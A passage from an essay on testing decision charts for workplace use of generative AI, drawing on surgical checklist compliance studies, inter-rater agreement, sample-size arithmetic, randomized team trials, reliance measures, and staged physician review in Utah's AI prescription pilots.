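Haynes and Gawande blamed Ontario's results on the province ordering hospitals to use a checklist without giving them enough support, and on Urbach's team measuring the results only a few months later. They also pointed to Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such fall among patients who didn't have operations. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training cut deaths by 22%.

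Urbach and Dimick replied that the hospitals in the second group had selected themselves. Deaths did not fall across South Carolina as a whole, and hospitals that finish a voluntary programme probably differ from those that drop out. They made the same objection to a Dutch study, in which patients were much less likely to die if staff had completed the whole checklist. A team may skip the checklist because the patient is already dying, in which case skipping it did not cause the danger.

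This is another form of the avalanche problem, because the researchers chose which cases to count by something closely tied to the outcome. A company would have the same problem if it compared staff who filled in its AI checklist with staff who didn't, because careful staff would be more likely to fill it in and would make fewer mistakes anyway.

Better trials haven't settled whether the surgical checklist works. One randomised trial cited in the debate, run in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, reviewed three meta-analyses that linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but rated confidence in all three "critically low".

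The two sides are fairly close on practice. Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from the training that comes with it, and Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using it for the sake of teamwork. Neither side gives an employer reason to expect much from a chart that is only emailed to staff. If an enthusiastic department gets good results from trying a chart with coaching, the company shouldn't expect the same when it makes the chart compulsory for everyone.

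### Ticked but not done

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. If that figure were accurate, poor compliance couldn't explain the disappointing results. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, didn't believe the figure.

Interviews support his doubts. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada. Several said that staff marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon said that nurses are "biased to mark it complete" because otherwise a manager will ask why the operation went ahead. Only a small fraction of those invited agreed to talk, and they may have been unusually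 critical.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' records. The records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed only 47%. Staff paused before the first cut in every operation, so a yes-or-no measure would have shown perfect compliance, but the pause typically lasted about 40 seconds and covered fewer than half of its eight items.

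The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. But this checklist is partly meant to get staff to speak up, and the records did not show the difference. The study covers one operating room where everyone had agreed to be filmed, so other hospitals could easily be worse.

An employer who asks staff to tick "I have verified this output" should expect similar records. Ticking the box takes a second, while reading the contract takes most of an hour, and the manager sees only the tick. The form where a worker enters the contract's main terms before seeing the chatbot's answers would be better evidence of checking, and an occasional audit would show whether her entries were right.

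### Where the comparison breaks down

Pilots and surgeons work under much closer supervision than most people who use chatbots. They train for years, need a licence, and seldom work alone. Either pilot can call for a go-around, and a nurse can stop an operation to ask about an allergy. An office worker using a chatbot has only a library web page for guidance, and has a deadline to meet. If airlines can't get pilots to follow a rule even with this training and supervision, a voluntary chart seems unlikely to do better.

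Other differences may make rules about AI easier to follow. A pilot makes a go-around with passengers on board and another crew member watching, while a worker can write her own summary without anyone knowing. She can also stop halfway or come back to it the next day. If staff use an approved chatbot, their employer can record every request and output, including the ordinary cases that avalanche researchers lack, but would still have to find out which outputs were wrong.

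Skiers and pilots can also be hurt by their own mistakes. When a worker skips a check and a wrong notice goes out, her employer or a customer has to deal with it, and she may never hear about it. She has less reason than a pilot to obey a warning, and she may not have the bad experience that would teach her to.

The surgical checklist is the least like Tiulkanov's flowchart, because the team never has to predict anything. They do the same few checks in every operation, whether or not it looks risky. The checklist is closer to a fixed list of clauses that a worker looks up in every contract. Even if it does save lives, that would be a reason to try such lists, but little evidence about whether people can sort their tasks by risk.

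## How a rule for generative AI could be validated

An employer could test a triage chart much as Stiell's team tested the ankle rules. The chart would need questions that two colleagues usually answer the same way, which few published charts have. Here is an invented chart for office staff.

1. Would an error in the output take more than an hour to put right? If not, rely on the AI.
2. Does the task depend on a picture or a scanned page?
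3. Did someone outside the company write the document? If the answers to 2 and 3 are both no, rely on the AI.
4. Is there a source in which you can look up every point in the output?
5. Would looking them up take less than half as long as doing the task by hand? If the answers to 4 and 5 are both yes, check the output first. Otherwise, do the task by hand.

Questions 2 and 3 are based on guesses about where the AI fails, and the test would show whether those guesses are right. Models have had trouble with images and with unusual contract terms, and a supplier's own contract is more likely to contain unusual terms than the company's template. If a supplier wrote the forty-page contract, the office worker gets "check first", because checking the summary takes her a quarter of the time writing one would.

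The company also has to define failure before it collects any data. For this chart, a failure is an error that would take more than an hour to fix.

### Real tasks and two users

The researchers should draw tasks at random from everything staff do in, say, a month. Testing the rule only on well-known chatbot errors would repeat the mistake of testing avalanche rules only on accidents. The chatbot's logs are the easiest source of tasks, but they leave out tasks that staff were too wary to give it. Asking staff at random times what they are working on would capture those tasks too.

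The tasks should also be new, because a model may have seen published test material during training. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of 51 recommendations for using and testing generative AI in literature reviews, cites an analysis of 29 papers on using language models to select studies. Of the papers that used published reviews as a benchmark, only one reported using reviews that the model couldn't have seen. A company's own recent contracts largely avoid this problem.

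Next, two people who normally do this kind of work apply the chart to each task separately, without seeing any output. This step is cheap, and if it goes badly the company can reword the chart before spending money on the rest. Suppose two colleagues sort 100 tasks like this, counting both "check first" and "do by hand" as flags:

| | Second colleague clears | Second colleague flags |
|---|---|---|
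| **First colleague clears** | 70 | 10 |
| **First colleague flags** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 tasks, which sounds good. But each of them clears 80% of the tasks, so they would agree on 68% even if they cleared tasks at random at that rate (0.8 × 0.8 for clearing plus 0.2 × 0.2 for flagging). Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

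Doctors using the original ankle rule agreed with a kappa of 0.56. A separate kappa for each question would show which one to rewrite. Question 5 is the most likely to need rewriting, since it requires an estimate.

### Running the model and marking its work

The researchers then give each task to one named version of the chatbot, in the words an employee would have used, and record the date and settings. They should repeat this several times, because the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend at least two runs, and want researchers to mark inconsistent results for further assessment instead of dropping them. With five runs, a task that the chatbot gets wrong once can count as a fifth of a failure.

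Testing a model only once on each task can give a misleading result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, running each agent only once in each condition to save time and money. One agent, GLM 5.3, solved 26 problems without web search but only 21 with it, largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Repeated runs don't replace more tasks, though, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The company would learn more from running 3,000 tasks once than from running 600 tasks five times.

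Two judges familiar with the work grade every output without knowing how the chart classified the task. They should write down the key facts from the source before seeing the chatbot's answer, or they may go along with its mistakes, as many of the radiologists did. A third person settles disagreements.

### When the judges are wrong

Chandra and colleagues first thought that GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in their test, had failed several problems that it had in fact solved. The experts who supplied the problems rechecked them and found subtle errors in their own solutions. After these were corrected, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Two problems also didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

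Mistakes by the judges matter more as the AI improves. Suppose a chatbot fails on ten of 1,000 tasks, and the judges wrongly mark 2% of its good outputs, or about 20, as failures. About 20 of the 30 recorded failures are then the judges' mistakes. A chart that flagged all ten real failures and a fifth of everything else would flag 14 of the 30 recorded failures, so its measured sensitivity would be 47% even though its true sensitivity was 100%.

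Judges can remove many of these mistakes by rechecking every output they failed. But rechecking those outputs alone can only raise the AI's score, because it can't uncover an error that the judges and the AI both made. Judges should also recheck a random sample of the outputs they passed.

The judges can check a notice period against the contract. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend a similar standard for extracting figures from studies, where the correct value is the one printed in the study. They leave open what should count as correct on tasks that depend on human judgement, since the people who set the standard can also be wrong.

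### What the chart has to beat

The chart has four rivals, and three of them need no chart or judgement at all.

| Rival | What the researchers need to collect |
|---|---|
| Staff use their own judgement | What each person would have done with the task, written down before they see the chart |
| Always use the AI, unchecked | The judges' marks |
| Never use the AI | A sample of the same tasks done by hand, marked in the same way |
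| Always check the AI | A sample of outputs that staff have checked, with a count of the errors they missed |

The company can compare all five policies by the time they take, including time lost to errors, or by net benefit. The share of correct verdicts would be a poor measure, because if 10% of tasks are failure tasks, a chart that clears every task is right 90% of the time.

Researchers who screen papers for a literature review have the same problem, because few of the papers are relevant. Kitchenham and colleagues describe a test of several language models on 9,695 articles. The most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant studies. A different model scored best on a measure that penalised missed studies more heavily, and it missed only 5.8%.

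### How many tasks it takes

Suppose the company wants to show that the chart misses no more than about 1% of failure tasks. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 failure tasks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if the researchers see none, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

To find 300 failure tasks, the researchers need about 3,000 tasks if the base rate of failure is 10%, or 30,000 if it is 1%.

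A five-question chart is unlikely to catch every task the chatbot fails, and a company that only wants a rough estimate of the chart's sensitivity can run a smaller test. If the chart caught 70 of 100 failed tasks, its true sensitivity would probably lie between 61% and 79%. If it caught 210 of 300, the range would narrow to between 65% and 75%. Specificity is easier to estimate precisely, since 3,000 tasks would include about 2,700 that the chatbot does well.

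Marking takes the most time. If a full check takes 45 minutes, as it did for the contract summary, having two judges mark each of 3,000 outputs would take 4,500 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. Most office tasks are shorter than the contract summary. The judges need to mark the cleared outputs as well as the flagged ones, because every failure the rule misses is among the cleared ones.

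### A trial in a working office

An accurate chart may still change nothing, so the company would also need a randomized trial. It should assign whole teams, because people at neighbouring desks will share a chart. Half the teams would get the chart and half an hour of practice with it. The rest would practise with the same chatbot for half an hour without the chart, so that the training alone can't explain a difference. The analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who never open the chart, because those who do open it are likely to be more careful staff.

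The trial should measure three outcomes:

- Errors that reach the final work. Judges who don't know which teams had the chart mark a random sample of what each team sent out.
- Time spent, including checking and later corrections.
- Good uses forgone. The researchers take a sample of tasks that staff did by hand, give them to the chatbot afterwards, and count how many it would have done well.

Without the last of these, a chart that frightened everyone away from the chatbot could look like a success.

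If 4% of the work done without the chart contains a serious error, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2%, it has to mark about 1,140 pieces of work in each group. Work from the same team tends to be alike, which raises the number needed. If each team supplies 100 pieces and 1% of the variation in errors is between teams, the number of pieces roughly doubles, so each group needs 23 teams. If the error rate is already down to 1%, detecting a fall to 0.5% takes about 4,700 pieces in each group, before adjusting for similarity within teams.

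The company should keep the control group, because even a sensible chart may do harm or have no effect. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to make people's reliance more appropriate had a positive effect in seven cases, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

### Agreement with the AI is a poor measure

The easiest measure to collect in such a trial is how often staff accept the chatbot's output. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often confuse measures of reliance with measures of appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the AI was right.

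Suppose a chatbot gives two offices 90 good summaries and ten bad ones each. The first office accepts all the good ones and rejects all the bad ones. The second rejects ten good ones and accepts the rest, including all ten bad ones. Both offices accept 90% of the chatbot's summaries.

Schemmer and colleagues' before-and-after method avoids this by measuring how often people switch to right advice and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. In the hotel review experiment, the first measure, relative AI reliance, was 30%, and the second, relative self-reliance, was 72%.

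The older method counts every wrong answer accepted as over-reliance. This includes a case where the chatbot writes 30 days instead of the contract's 90 and the worker would have written 30 anyway. Schemmer's method leaves that case out because the advice didn't change her answer.

The before-and-after method requires people to do the task before they see the AI's answer, which removes most of the reason for using a chatbot. A trial could do this with a small sample of tasks and measure only the final errors in the rest. As Raees and Papangelis point out, these measures also come mostly from tasks with one right answer, which generative AI outputs often lack. For a contract summary, researchers could score the notice period, the indemnity and the liability limit separately.

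### An expiry date

In 2023, it was sensible to advise people against using chatbots for mathematics. That year, participants in a study by Mozannar and colleagues learned that GPT-3.5 got only 60% of elementary mathematics questions right. In September 2026, OpenAI released *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. If a chart is undated, its readers can't tell that the 2023 advice describes a different generation of models. But the company should retest the entry before deleting it, because its office chatbot may be less capable than the system that solved the problem.

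An update can also undermine a chart by changing where the AI makes mistakes. In another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI until they had learned when to trust it, then replaced it with a more accurate version. If the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one, people and AI together did worse than before. The researchers also found that ordinary retraining introduced new errors of this kind in real models for predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk.

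The same could happen with a chart. Suppose a chatbot fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a chart flags 70 of those failures along with 20% of the other tasks. An update then fixes 80 of the failures but causes 30 new ones on tasks the chatbot used to do well. The chart should still flag about 14 of the 20 remaining old failures, but only about six of the 30 new ones. The chatbot now fails half as often, but the chart still misses 30 failures, so its sensitivity has fallen from 70% to 40%.

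Anyone who makes a decision aid should therefore state which model they tested, when, and what would trigger a new test. For the five-question chart, the triggers might be a new version of the model, six months since the last test, or three failures among the 50 cleared outputs that the company audits each month. If 1% of cleared outputs normally fail, three or more failures in 50 would occur by chance in about one month in 70.

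Version numbers alone don't show every change to a chatbot. Kitchenham and colleagues warn that suppliers also change safety filters, hidden instructions and the way the software reads documents, sometimes daily and without telling anyone. The company could keep 100 tasks that the chatbot used to get right and rerun them every week. If the chatbot still gets them all right, new errors probably affect fewer than 3% of such tasks.

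### Testing on a local sample

Few offices have the resources for a full validation. Kitchenham and colleagues propose a smaller test for research teams that have thousands of papers to screen. Two people normally screen every paper, and the test is meant to establish whether a chatbot could replace one of them.

The team first decides what performance would be good enough and what to do if the chatbot falls short. Two people then screen a random sample of perhaps 5% to 20% of the papers and settle their disagreements. The chatbot screens the same papers at least twice. The team compares the chatbot's answers with the agreed ones, calculates confidence intervals, and adds up the money and time spent, including the time people spent writing prompts. If the results are good enough, one person and the chatbot screen the rest.

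A contracts department could do much the same, but it should set its sample size as a number of contracts rather than a percentage. Five per cent of 20,000 papers is 1,000, which is plenty. Five per cent of 400 contracts is only 20, and if the chatbot got all 20 right, it might still fail on as many as 14% of the rest.

Suppose the department tests 80 of its 400 contracts, and the chatbot fails on eight. Even if the chart flags all eight, its true miss rate could be as high as 31%. But if the chart clears 60 of the 80 summaries and none of those 60 contains a failure, the failure rate among cleared summaries is probably below 5%. That limit is more useful to a manager because it measures the risk of following a "rely" verdict. It is also close to 4.6%, the failure rate at which the office worker, who catches 60% of errors, could stop checking.

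Kitchenham and colleagues call their guidelines preliminary. They based them on thought experiments, a quick review of existing guidance and their own experience, then compared them with other guidelines. They haven't shown that teams who follow their guidelines make fewer mistakes.

### Removing checks in stages

Another substitute is to start by checking everything and check less only as good results accumulate. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.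 After that, a physician reviews only a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

For the last stage, ABC News reports monthly reviews of a 10% sample, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports weekly reviews of a sample. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

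Meeting these conditions would prove less than it seems to. If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, though for acne cream it is surely far lower. If the physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The physicians also see the AI's prescription before they judge it, which may make them more likely to agree. Having them write their own prescription first would be a better test.

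Another Utah pilot, for renewing psychiatric medication, has stricter conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. A larger sample makes a stricter limit meaningful, and mistakes with psychiatric medication could be more serious than choosing the wrong cream.

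An office could use the same stages for outputs that pass the checks in its chart. Staff would fully check the first 100 before using them, review the next 400 after use, and then audit a sample. Reviewing outputs after use makes sense when people can still undo a mistake, as when a patient can stop using a cream. A company may not be able to withdraw a cancellation notice, so summaries that lead to one should stay in the first stage for longer.

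If the model changes, the office should return to the first stage, at least briefly. As a related safeguard, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all the parties to sign a written approval for any amendment to Nolla's approved proposal, which includes its safety procedures.

### When the model changes before the trial is over

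A trial that took as long as the work on the ankle rules would be too slow, because a new model would arrive before the company had finished testing the old one. An office trial could be much faster. A department can produce 100 pieces of work in a few weeks, and the judges can assess each piece as soon as it is finished. If the supplier updates the chatbot halfway through, both groups get the update at the same time, so the comparison between them is still fair. The result then describes a mixture of two models, but the researchers can report the periods before and after the update separately if they have enough data.

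Much of the work can also be reused when the model is updated. The chart's kappa, the 3,000 tasks, the chart's verdicts on them and the facts that the judges took from the sources don't depend on the model. Running a new model on the old tasks might take a day. The judges would still have to mark the new outputs, but they could do it faster with the facts already written down. How often staff follow the chart would probably change more slowly than the model does, although a run of good answers might make them less willing to check.

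Kitchenham and colleagues recommend that every new literature review also test the current tools. A company could similarly add a few dozen newly marked tasks to its test set each month and drop the oldest. This would keep its estimates roughly current without a new project for each model.

The objection is harder to answer when the model is very good. A newer model would probably be released before the judges finished marking 30,000 tasks. The company could still audit 300 random outputs in a few weeks. If it found only three or four failures, each no worse than the wrong cancellation notice in the contract example, the chart would probably take more time than it saved.
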